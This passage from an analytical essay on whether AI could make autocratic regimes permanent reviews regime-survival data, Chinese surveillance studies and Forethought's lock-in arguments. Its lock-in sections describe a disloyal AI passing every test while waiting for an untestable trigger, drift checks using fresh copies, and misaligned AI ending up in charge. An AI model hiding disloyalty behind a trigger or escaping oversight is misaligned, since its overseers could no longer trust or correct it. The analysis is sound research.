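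China's government faced mass protests in the same year as East Germany's. One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, and the authorities imprisoned him. Other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A few refusals don't prevent a crackdown if the rulers can find other units that will obey.

Geddes and colleagues traced what became of the 16 countries that had communist governments in 1988. Five of those states ceased to exist, and Afghanistan fell to warlords. Five of the remaining ten democratized. The other five, nearly a third of the original 16, kept their old regimes while communism collapsed elsewhere. They are China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam, and all five still have communist or formerly communist ruling parties.

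### North Korea

North Korea is the strongest evidence that totalitarianism can last. The Kim family has ruled since the state was founded in September 1948. That is 78 years, four more than communists ruled Russia. Power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. The regime also survived the loss of Soviet aid and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps many more.

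The Kims have kept soldiers, police and senior officials loyal through privilege and terror. The state ranks families by their supposed political loyalty, and can punish three generations of a family for one member's offence. Kim Jong Un had his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013. China has supplied food and fuel through most of the country's crises, and nuclear weapons now make an invasion very unlikely.

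The North Korean regime's age is weaker evidence of permanence than it seems. With an exit rate of 2% a year, about the rate for monarchies, a regime would have a 21% chance of lasting 78 years. With a rate of 0.2%, the chance would be 86%. North Korea's survival therefore favours the lower rate by only about four to one. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, since people pick North Korea as an example because it has lasted.

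### Recent endings

Syria's regime fell faster than Spain's or Poland's. Rebels began an offensive in late November 2024, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia on 8 December. His family had ruled since 1970, and its Ba'ath party since 1963. His underpaid soldiers mostly did not fight, even though he had announced a 50% pay rise for career soldiers that week. His ally Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, another ally. More than half a million people had died since the civil war began in 2011.

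Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009. In the summer of 2024, students began protesting over government jobs. The United Nations estimates that security forces killed up to 1,400 people. The army then declined to shoot civilians to enforce a curfew, and Hasina fled to India on 5 August.

Neither country had become a democracy by the end of 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as "closed autocracies", which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Bangladesh still had an unelected interim government then, and held an election in February 2026.

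Two other cases show that replacing a leader may change little. In October 2025, an army unit in Madagascar sided with young protesters and the president fled, but a colonel took his place. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, so the ruling group initially stayed in power.

Hungary, by contrast, changed its government peacefully. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010 and had weakened the courts and the independent press. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), the research project behind the Democracy Report, had classified the country as an autocracy since 2018. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reported that Orbán conceded defeat on 12 April after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament. With nearly all ballots counted, Tisza had 53.6% of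 the vote and Orbán's Fidesz party had 37.8%, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*.

An autocrat who loses an election and leaves does not easily fit a definition of autocracy based on whether voters can remove the government. V-Dem classifies Hungary as an "electoral autocracy", a regime that holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough. An opposition can still win such elections if enough people support it and officials count the votes honestly. Hungary is good evidence that electoral autocracies can end, but weak evidence about totalitarian regimes, which do not let opponents compete.

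### Whose cooperation a regime needs

Each of these regimes depended on people who could have refused to cooperate, and in most of them enough people eventually did.

| Way out | People the regime needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elite split | Ministers, legislators and party officials | Spain, 1976 |
| Military defection | Officers and soldiers with orders to shoot | Soviet Union, 1991; Bangladesh, 2024 |
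| Mass protest | Police, workers and citizens who had kept quiet | East Germany, 1989 |
| A leader's death | The heir, and officials who had to accept the heir | Spain, 1975 |
| War | Soldiers, commanders and allied governments | Syria, 2024 |
| Foreign pressure | Foreign protectors, arms suppliers and lenders | Poland, 1989; Taiwan, 1986–87 |
| Lost election | Vote counters, judges and leaders who accept defeat | Hungary, 2026 |

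The ways out of autocracy usually work together. Protesters in Leipzig had a better chance because Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and so did Syrian rebels because Assad's foreign allies did not come to his rescue.

Autocracies usually survive the death of their leader. In "When Dictators Die" (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. An AI system that kept a dead ruler's policies in place would therefore prevent only the few regime endings that deaths cause directly. It could have a larger effect on slow changes in a regime's values, like the change in Spain between Franco and Juan Carlos.

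No regime in the data ruled the world, so all of them had neighbours who could fight them, shelter their exiles or show their citizens a better life. A world autocracy would face none of these dangers. But even if outside forces caused half of all exits, removing them would only halve the exit rate, unless the internal causes also depended on outside forces. Some clearly do, as in Taiwan, whose rulers might have resisted reform longer if they had not needed American weapons.

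Every regime in the data also depended on human soldiers and officials. This is the more serious limit, because nearly every row of the table includes someone who could disobey. If machines reliably did the work of soldiers and officials, the historical exit rate would be a poor guide to how long an autocracy could last.

### How often democratic decline reverses

V-Dem's researchers at the University of Gothenburg track gradual changes as well as the fall of regimes. They ask more than 4,200 country experts to rate elections, courts, the press and other institutions. They record an episode of autocratization when small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. An episode can occur in a country that remains a democracy or in an autocracy that becomes harsher.

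Nord (2025) counted 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, of which 102, or 52%, became "U-turns". Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues had introduced this category in *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2024) for declines in democracy closely followed by renewed democratization. In current use, the recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline. In the published version of their study (2025), they reported that 73% of episodes in the past thirty years became U-turns, and that about 90% of all U-turns restored or improved the earlier level of democracy.

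These figures are a reason to doubt that democratic decline is usually permanent. But they don't measure how often established dictatorships end, because many of the episodes were declines that never became dictatorships. A policy brief from the V-Dem Institute is more relevant. According to the brief, 46% of the declines that began in democracies were reversed after democracy had broken down, though most of these recoveries came after only a short period of autocracy.

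The recoveries are often fragile too. Of the countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994, nearly 90% failed to sustain for five years the level of democracy they had regained. Countries in the middle of the scale seem to move often in both directions. This is bad for their citizens, but it is also evidence that the autocracies they pass through are not permanent.

The current trend is towards autocracy. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and found that 74% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and only 18 more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 had been democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those 28 were no longer democracies. In some countries, including Russia and Türkiye, the decline has ended only because a stable autocracy is now in place.

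How alarming the decline in democracy looks depends on the measure. Weighted by population, democracy has fallen to its 1978 level, largely because of declines in a few huge countries such as India. If every country counts equally, it has fallen only to its 1995 level. Kaufman (2025) argues that the number of outright democratic collapses is far from catastrophic, although many more countries have lost ground without collapsing. He quotes the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who noted in 2023 that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to its record high.

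The Democracy Report also draws on work by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, who finds the present wave of autocratization worse than the 1930s wave in length, scope and magnitude. According to Re: Russia, Lindberg also says that today's declines are slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century, and produce less consolidated regimes. If so, more countries are sliding into autocracy, but the typical result may be easier to reverse.

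### Emergencies that outlast the danger

The Reichstag fire of February 1933 is the classic case of rulers using a survivable attack to take lasting powers. The fire burned Germany's parliament building and killed nobody. The next day, the government issued a decree suspending freedom of speech, assembly and the press, which stayed in force until the Allies defeated Germany in 1945.

Emergency powers can last for decades if no world war ends them. Egypt declared a state of emergency after Islamist militants assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and kept it until 2012. Syria's lasted from 1963 to 2011. Both governments were autocratic before they declared these emergencies, so the powers helped preserve autocracy more than they created it.

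In "Autocratization by Decree" (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested whether emergencies also harm democracies. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, they found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. If the usual chance of decline were 4% a year, it would rise to 7%. Most democracies would still not decline in any given year of emergency, but the added risk would build up if the emergency lasted for decades.

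Causation may also run the other way, because leaders who already want more power are more likely to declare emergencies. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele declared one in March 2022 after gangs killed dozens of people in one weekend. His allies in congress renewed it month after month, and police arrested tens of thousands of people. Congress abolished presidential term limits in 2025. But according to Nord and colleagues, El Salvador's sharpest democratic decline came between 2019 and 2021, before the emergency.

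COVID-19 came closer to a worldwide test, since almost every government took emergency measures at about the same time. V-Dem tracked whether those measures broke democratic standards, for instance by having no time limit, discriminating against minorities or restricting the press. In its 2021 report, V-Dem found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23, while most other democracies largely kept to the standards. Autocracies did much worse. V-Dem's researchers also found no sign that governments saved more lives by breaking the standards.

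Hungary's government was among those that kept emergency powers longest. In March 2020, parliament let Orbán rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that power in June, but the government returned to emergency rule later in the pandemic and continued it from 2022, citing the war in Ukraine. The emergency powers outlasted the pandemic by years, but Orbán still lost the 2026 election.

Most countries lifted their COVID-19 restrictions, which is encouraging, but people can clearly tell when the danger from a pandemic has passed. They would have no such sign after an attack that showed how easily AI could help someone make a weapon, because the capability would still exist once the attackers were dead or in prison. France's response to the Paris attacks of 2015, which killed 130 people, may be a closer parallel. The government ended the state of emergency after nearly two years, but first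 moved some of the emergency police powers into ordinary law.

Governments can quickly repurpose emergency health measures to stop protests. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red COVID-19 health codes, which barred their holders from travelling, to more than 1,300 people with deposits at failing rural banks. Many of the depositors had been planning to protest. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials and restored the codes.

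## Field studies: does surveillance make autocracies last?

Researchers have tried to test whether digital tools like Zhengzhou's health codes help autocrats keep control. Most of the direct evidence comes from China in the 2000s and 2010s, when police were installing databases, street cameras and facial recognition. Those tools were much weaker than today's AI systems, and the studies mostly measure protests, arrests and spending, not whether a regime survives.

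### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps China's government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the firms that make it. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports. They also picked out 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms, from a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province bought a system to cover at least 30 million people.

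They then followed 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations).

A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for technology, so the correlation alone does not show that unrest causes the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They used a statistical procedure to choose, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest attributable to the weather led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

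It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much favourable weather increased protest, and whether the increase was smaller where police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, but cameras alone made no difference.

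AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably does not come from local governments being richer or better run. Differences in past unrest and in local leaders' ambitions did not explain it either. But only the weather was random in this test. The police chose where to buy AI, and a force that bought facial recognition may also have recruited more informers or trained its riot squads better.

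The estimate is also imprecise. With the full set of controls, AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest by 28%, with a plausible range from about 2% to 54%. This measures how strongly unrest responds to weather, not the total amount of unrest. In quarters with average weather, a larger stock of AI was associated with almost no change in unrest, and a larger combined stock of AI and cameras was associated with more unrest. Police probably added equipment where unrest was growing, which would explain the second pattern, but the total number of protests that AI prevented is still unknown.

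### The benefit to AI firms

The purchases also seem to have helped the firms. Two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Contracts with other government agencies in places with similar unrest had a smaller effect. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police contracts give firms access to large amounts of government data, which the firms can use to develop other products.

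Firms with these security contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. That is surprisingly large, since only 1% of such firms exported between 2014 and 2021. The estimate gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so it presumably describes big companies better than typical ones.

If unrest leads a government to buy surveillance AI, the purchases improve the AI, and better AI reduces unrest, the regime could become steadily harder to remove. A regime could last forever only if its chance of losing power each year kept falling like this. But the study covers about six years and does not show that the effect on unrest grew as the software improved. The cycle might also slow down, since a government that faces less unrest has less reason to buy. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's stability so far has not come mainly from AI.

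### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance could reduce unrest by helping police arrest organizers in advance. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) assumes that a dictator's opponents include many moderates, whom better public services would satisfy, and a few radicals, who are much more expensive to win over. A ruler who cannot tell them apart spends money on everyone, so that the radicals have few people to lead. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, it is cheaper to jail them and spend less on everyone else.

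Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 later, so Xu could compare how county budgets changed in the two groups.

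Counties with a finished system raised their spending on public security by 4% to 12% more than counties without one, depending on the method. Their welfare and farm spending grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so that spending does not fully explain it.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Afterwards, the pilot counties averaged about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have. The average across all counties was 0.13, so this is a large proportional rise, but it adds up to only about 60 known prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. The true figure is probably higher, since the database misses arrests that nobody reported abroad.

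Other results are harder to interpret. Grain output in the pilot counties fell by about 5% relative to other counties, which Xu counts as evidence that governments were neglecting public goods. Output could also have fallen because places suited to street cameras were losing farmland to growing cities. Xu controlled for population and industry, which makes this explanation less likely but may not rule it out.

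By 2017, pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests police may have already arrested most dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from surveillance. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then. Xu concludes that digital surveillance was effective for at least four years, which is too short for us to learn much about permanence.

The shift away from welfare could make a regime more fragile in the long run. People who receive less from the government have less reason to defend it, so a ruler who relies on identifying opponents may be in more danger if the surveillance system fails or the police stop cooperating. Xu did not test this.

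### Digital repression and the length of autocratic rule

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, March 2020) compared dictatorships in many countries. It defined digital repression broadly, to include internet shutdowns, censorship and online disinformation as well as AI surveillance. Dictatorships that used more digital repression had a lower risk of protest. They also relied more on torture and imprisonment, so the digital tools seem to have made violence easier to target without replacing it.

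Frantz and colleagues found only weak evidence that digital repression prolongs regimes. The association was small and statistically insignificant, though their data covered too few years to rule out a real effect. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright sounded much more confident in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay for general readers, where they called digital autocracies "far more durable" than earlier or less technologically skilled ones. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average.

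Those averages do not show that digital repression kept the surviving regimes in power. A regime that lasts longer has more time to buy technology, and a rich, well-organized regime can afford the technology but could also survive without it. According to the essay, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since then. Much of that increase could be because military juntas, which usually fall quickly, have become much rarer.

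Cambodia is the essay's main example. In August 2013, after a disputed election, one internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook. Hun Sen's government later announced a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and took broad powers over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used force against protesters, and in 2017 the supreme court dissolved the main opposition party. Either of these could have reduced protests without any digital tools.

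Even if surveillance sharply reduced protest, it would not come close to making autocracy permanent. According to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, protests unseated 10 of the 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017, and elections removed another 19, often after mass protests. The table applies those shares to the long-run rate at which autocracies have ended, about 5% a year.

| What surveillance prevents | Chance of ending per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
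|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| Half of all falls to protest | 4.4% | 15 years | 1.1% |
| All falls to protest | 3.9% | 18 years | 2% |
| All falls to protest or elections | 1.7% | 40 years | 18% |

In the last case, a regime would have about 3 chances in 100 million of lasting 1,000 years. The calculation is crude, because people who cannot protest may support a coup instead. Surveillance could also prevent coups, since rulers can use it on their own officials, which would lower the exit rate further. But preventing protest alone leaves most of the ways that autocracies end.

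### Language models and exported systems

Older censorship software mostly searched for forbidden words, while a language model can recognize a complaint that avoids them. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked data set of about 133,000 examples that somebody had prepared for a language model to classify. It included Chinese posts about rural poverty and police officers extorting money from businesses. The leak shows that somebody was building a tool to find politically sensitive posts, but it does not show how well the tool worked or whether it prevented any protest.

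OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool could monitor protests in Western countries and send reports to Chinese security services. Banning accounts on a developer's own service cannot stop a government from running an open model on its own computers.

In "Generative Propaganda" (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues found that a propaganda website with links to Russia published more after it began using OpenAI's GPT-3, and that its articles stayed about as persuasive. The articles were aimed at Americans, who could easily find other views. The effect could be larger where a government also blocks rival sources, or smaller where people have long distrusted what the state tells them.

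Governments can buy these systems if they are unable to build them. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms. In a later paper, "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), they found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy this technology from China, particularly in years of unrest. Firms from Israel, Italy and the United States have also sold surveillance technology to authoritarian governments.

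Exports of surveillance technology could help many more autocracies survive, but they also make governments dependent on foreign companies for updates, spare parts and training. A government could lose this support if relations broke down. That risk would give outside powers some influence over it, as the United States had over Taiwan when it supplied the island's weapons.

### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

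East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history. By 1989, its security service, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, at least 500,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. The regime fell anyway. The Stasi could identify opponents, but that was of little use once the security forces stopped blocking mass marches.

China's protests of November 2022 are a more direct test, because the country was full of cameras and the government had tracked people's movements for almost three years to control COVID-19. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed pandemic barriers for trapping the victims. Within days, people protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. A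 few called on Xi Jinping to resign.

Surveillance did not stop these protests from starting or spreading, but it probably helped to end them. Police used phone data to trace attendees and arrested some of them. In early December, the government abandoned most of its COVID restrictions, though the cost of the policy and the spread of the virus were also pushing it to do so. The protesters may have changed a policy without seriously threatening the regime. This fits the findings on facial recognition, which weakened the link between favourable conditions and unrest without eliminating it.

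Cutting off the internet also hurts rulers, because businesses and ordinary people need it. Feldstein's *How Dictators Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders Choices* describes a wave of repression that uses internet blocking, targeted surveillance and disinformation to prevent mass demonstrations. Bangladesh's government shut down the internet for several days in July 2024, but Sheikh Hasina still lost power in August. Iran's shutdown in November 2019, however, helped the authorities contain protests.

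Opponents of an autocracy can use some of the same tools. After Belarus's disputed 2020 election, an activist showed how facial recognition could identify masked riot police, and hackers later stole police databases. Exposure could make officers less willing to beat protesters, since their neighbours would know what they had done. But Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power, and governments usually have far more cameras, data and computing power than their opponents.

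People's reactions may also change as surveillance becomes familiar. Xu later found that digital surveillance reduces political participation and that governments can expand it quickly because citizens barely notice it (summarized in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022). *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether people know the state intends to control them. People might therefore accept street cameras but resist once they learn the cameras have a political purpose.

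Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risks of disobeying. A government could respond by punishing people more often, but that would make the surveillance more visible and might provoke resistance.

### What rulers fail to learn

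A dictator who punishes criticism hears less of it, and so knows less about how people feel. Digital surveillance partly offsets this by letting police track what people read, where they go and whom they meet. But Xu acknowledges that arresting more people could teach everyone else to hide their views, which would leave the ruler worse informed in the long run. He expects governments to keep much of their repression quiet for this reason.

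AI may inherit the problem from its training data. In "The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control", the political scientist Eddie Yang trained censorship models on Chinese social media data and found they were less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. People who fear punishment reveal less of what they think online, so the models have fewer examples to learn from. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people suddenly spoke openly and the government most needed the models to work.

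More data of the same kind did not easily solve this problem, but data from freer countries helped because people there discuss the forbidden subjects openly. A world autocracy would have no free country to learn from, so it might lose accuracy as it gained control. It could still use old records or let people criticize it on a few subjects. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that China's government already tolerates many online complaints about corrupt local officials, which help it monitor those officials.

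With better models, an autocracy might also infer people's opinions from behaviour that is hard to fake, such as purchases or small changes in routine. If so, hiding their views would protect people less than it did in East Germany. Yang's experiment tested only the censorship of text, so it gives little reason to expect every form of surveillance to fail in the same way.

### The people who still run the system

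Facial recognition has changed the work of Chinese police more than it has removed the need for them. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Software can find a face in a crowd, but officers still have to decide what to do and make the arrest.

In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organizations, so it depends on many people outside the police. Local staff who check on residents or enforce restrictions can warn a neighbour, ignore an order or report that all is well. They can also abuse their powers for their own purposes, as the officials in Zhengzhou did.

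A smaller workforce could make defection less likely, because rulers would have fewer people to watch and could pay each more. It could also make each defection more damaging, since one technician with the right access might disable a system that replaced hundreds of patrol officers. The studies do not measure which effect is larger. All of them cover regimes that still needed people to make arrests, so they cannot show how long an autocracy would last if machines did that work too.

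## Arguments that AI could make a regime permanent

Every autocracy on record has needed people to make its arrests and fight its wars. Most arguments that AI could make a regime permanent start from the claim that AI could do this work instead. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest version in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

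### What the argument assumes

By AGI, Finnveden and colleagues mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They do not assume that it is smarter than people. They make three claims, each of which needs more than the one before:

- With AGI, people could preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build an AI-run institution that would very probably pursue those goals faithfully until something outside stopped it, or the goals themselves required it to stop. This assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.
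- Such an institution could last for at least millions of years if the great majority of military and economic powers agreed to create it and equipped it to fend off outside threats.

The claim about millions of years therefore assumes that no serious rival exists. All three claims concern what technology would allow, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to use it that way. They do not claim that any dictator with AGI would rule forever, and they accept that the necessary technology might arrive some time after AGI.

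They call a feature of the world locked in once its long-run future has become much less uncertain. A locked-in feature may still be possible to change. For example, a dictator who could free his subjects any day, but almost certainly never will, has locked in their lack of freedom.

A regime has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its chance of ending each year is about 1 in 1.4 million. Autocracy in a country has historically ended at a rate of 2.4% to 3% a year, so the rate would have to fall roughly 40,000-fold. That would require almost completely removing the causes of past endings, which better policing could not do.

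### Storing a goal

Founders of states have mostly left their wishes in writing, which doesn't cover questions they never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. But an AI system could spend years learning what a state's founders wanted, including in unusual cases, and their successors could save it and consult it later. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

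Stored data can decay, but copying protects it. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and a computer uses the value that most copies show. The majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies, and about once in 2 billion with eleven. More efficient codes give similar protection with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Protecting a calculation of *w* steps this way takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even for very long calculations.

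If the institution also keeps copies in many places, no local accident can destroy them all. But as with scattered groups of survivors, having many copies doesn't protect against something that strikes them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to treat small hardware faults as independent across copies, but not larger disruptions. Treating design mistakes as independent also seems wrong, since every copy would inherit them.

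### AI systems in place of people

AI systems would also have to act on the stored goal by commanding the army, producing energy and doing everything else the institution needs. They could make accidental mistakes, because an institution with enough backups could recover from them, but they could never deliberately try to bring the institution down.

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think that rulers who only wanted stability would face an easier version of it. These rulers could use AI systems of roughly human ability, which would be easier to check than much smarter ones. If they were already dominant, they could ban competing systems and take as long as they liked to test their own. They might also accept an AI whose values were only close to their own, since a long line of human heirs would probably stray further.

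A ruler gains these advantages only after becoming dominant, and a race for dominance encourages haste. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no time to solve alignment once AGI is in wide use. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge if people fail to solve alignment, so they do not think this failure would bring back ordinary politics.

### Keeping the goal from drifting

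Error correction makes a program run as written, but it does not stop a learning system from changing its values. An AI that governs must learn new facts, and if its goals are intertwined with the rest of its knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning could alter those goals. The concepts its goals depend on could also change in meaning. For example, an AI told to preserve "the nation" might have to decide whether digital copies of citizens are part of the nation.

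Finnveden and colleagues propose several checks. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief many fresh copies in different ways and take a majority vote. Answers that changed with the order of the arguments would be a warning sign. When an AI works on a long engineering project, the institution could require copies that have spent much less time on the problem to approve each design. It could also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

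Each of these checks has a weakness. A disloyal system could behave well in every test while waiting for a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Inspection might reveal the plan, but only with much better tools than researchers have now. Fresh copies become less useful as the world changes. A system that knew only its founders' world would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a dispute several centuries later, and that learning could change its values.

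As a last resort, the institution could forbid the kinds of thinking that lead to drift. It could halt philosophy or, at the extreme, all technological and social change, so that no unfamiliar question ever arose. A completely stagnant society could still last millions of years on Earth, so Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that the institution could last that long. They are less sure about billions or trillions of years, which would require space travel.

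They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. This assessment is fair, but it leaves room for doubt that such a regime would be permanent, because engineers usually discover how a complex system fails by running it, and nobody has run a regime of this kind.

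### Natural disasters and human opponents

Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilization would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so an AI-run institution would need to withstand natural disasters better than humanity can to be likely to last that long. Finnveden and colleagues think it would. Diseases do not infect computers, and large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight. An institution with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could wait for the dust to clear.

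Human opponents could be harder to guard against than natural disasters because they can invent new ways to attack. Finnveden and colleagues answer this by assuming a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of reliably loyal AI agents, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Such an institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Renting eight chips around the clock for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's annual output.

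Computing would have to become about 70 times cheaper to cut that cost to a tenth of 2022 world output. Prices have historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, though current chips are approaching physical limits. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need so much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about hacking, since a centralized system might be open to attacks that would do less damage in a divided world.

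### Succession and life without comparison

The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion from the history of totalitarian states. His chapter on the subject appeared in a 2008 book about global catastrophic risks, and he posted highlights on Econlib in 2005. He asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. If succession loosens these regimes, a ruler who could guarantee a faithful successor might keep one going indefinitely.

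Caplan argued that a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries, if any exist, or fall dangerously far behind. But what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession, and the greatest political danger was movement towards world government, because a single government would leave no freer countries to compare it with.

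Researchers disagree about how much a ruler's death matters. Stalin's government had a programme to extend his life, and according to 80,000 Hours, Caplan thought that if it had succeeded, there was an 80% chance Stalin would still rule Russia today. But Anders Sandberg found, in an analysis cited by Finnveden and colleagues, that dictators would have stayed in power only about four years longer on average if nobody aged, because most lose power in other ways first.

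Sandberg's average may not apply to rulers as secure as Stalin or Mao, who both died in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that regimes usually survive their leader's death, but this does not refute all of Caplan's argument, because a surviving regime can still become much less brutal. An AI heir would matter most in the few very secure regimes, which are also the most likely to last.

MacAskill suggests that rulers might avoid the problem of succession by stopping their own ageing or copying their minds onto computers. He imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might not work well, since each copy would presumably want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that copies of human brains could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

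Rulers could also design future subjects who sincerely support the regime. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments might one day choose children's preferences too. Caplan wrote in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who could design willing servants would have little need for terror, so a permanent autocracy might look much gentler than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century.

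MacAskill's most detailed proposal is a constitution that AI enforces. A government would align an AGI with the constitution and build every military and police machine to obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reload the original to check that later versions had not changed. The method would help preserve whichever system its first users chose, including a democracy, which could use it to guarantee elections.

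A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. If the periods keep doubling and the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 48% chance of lasting roughly 1,300 years and a 17% chance of lasting 1.3 million. It would still fall eventually unless its odds improved from one period to the next, but it could come much closer to permanence than any known autocracy has.

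### How a small group could stop needing everyone else

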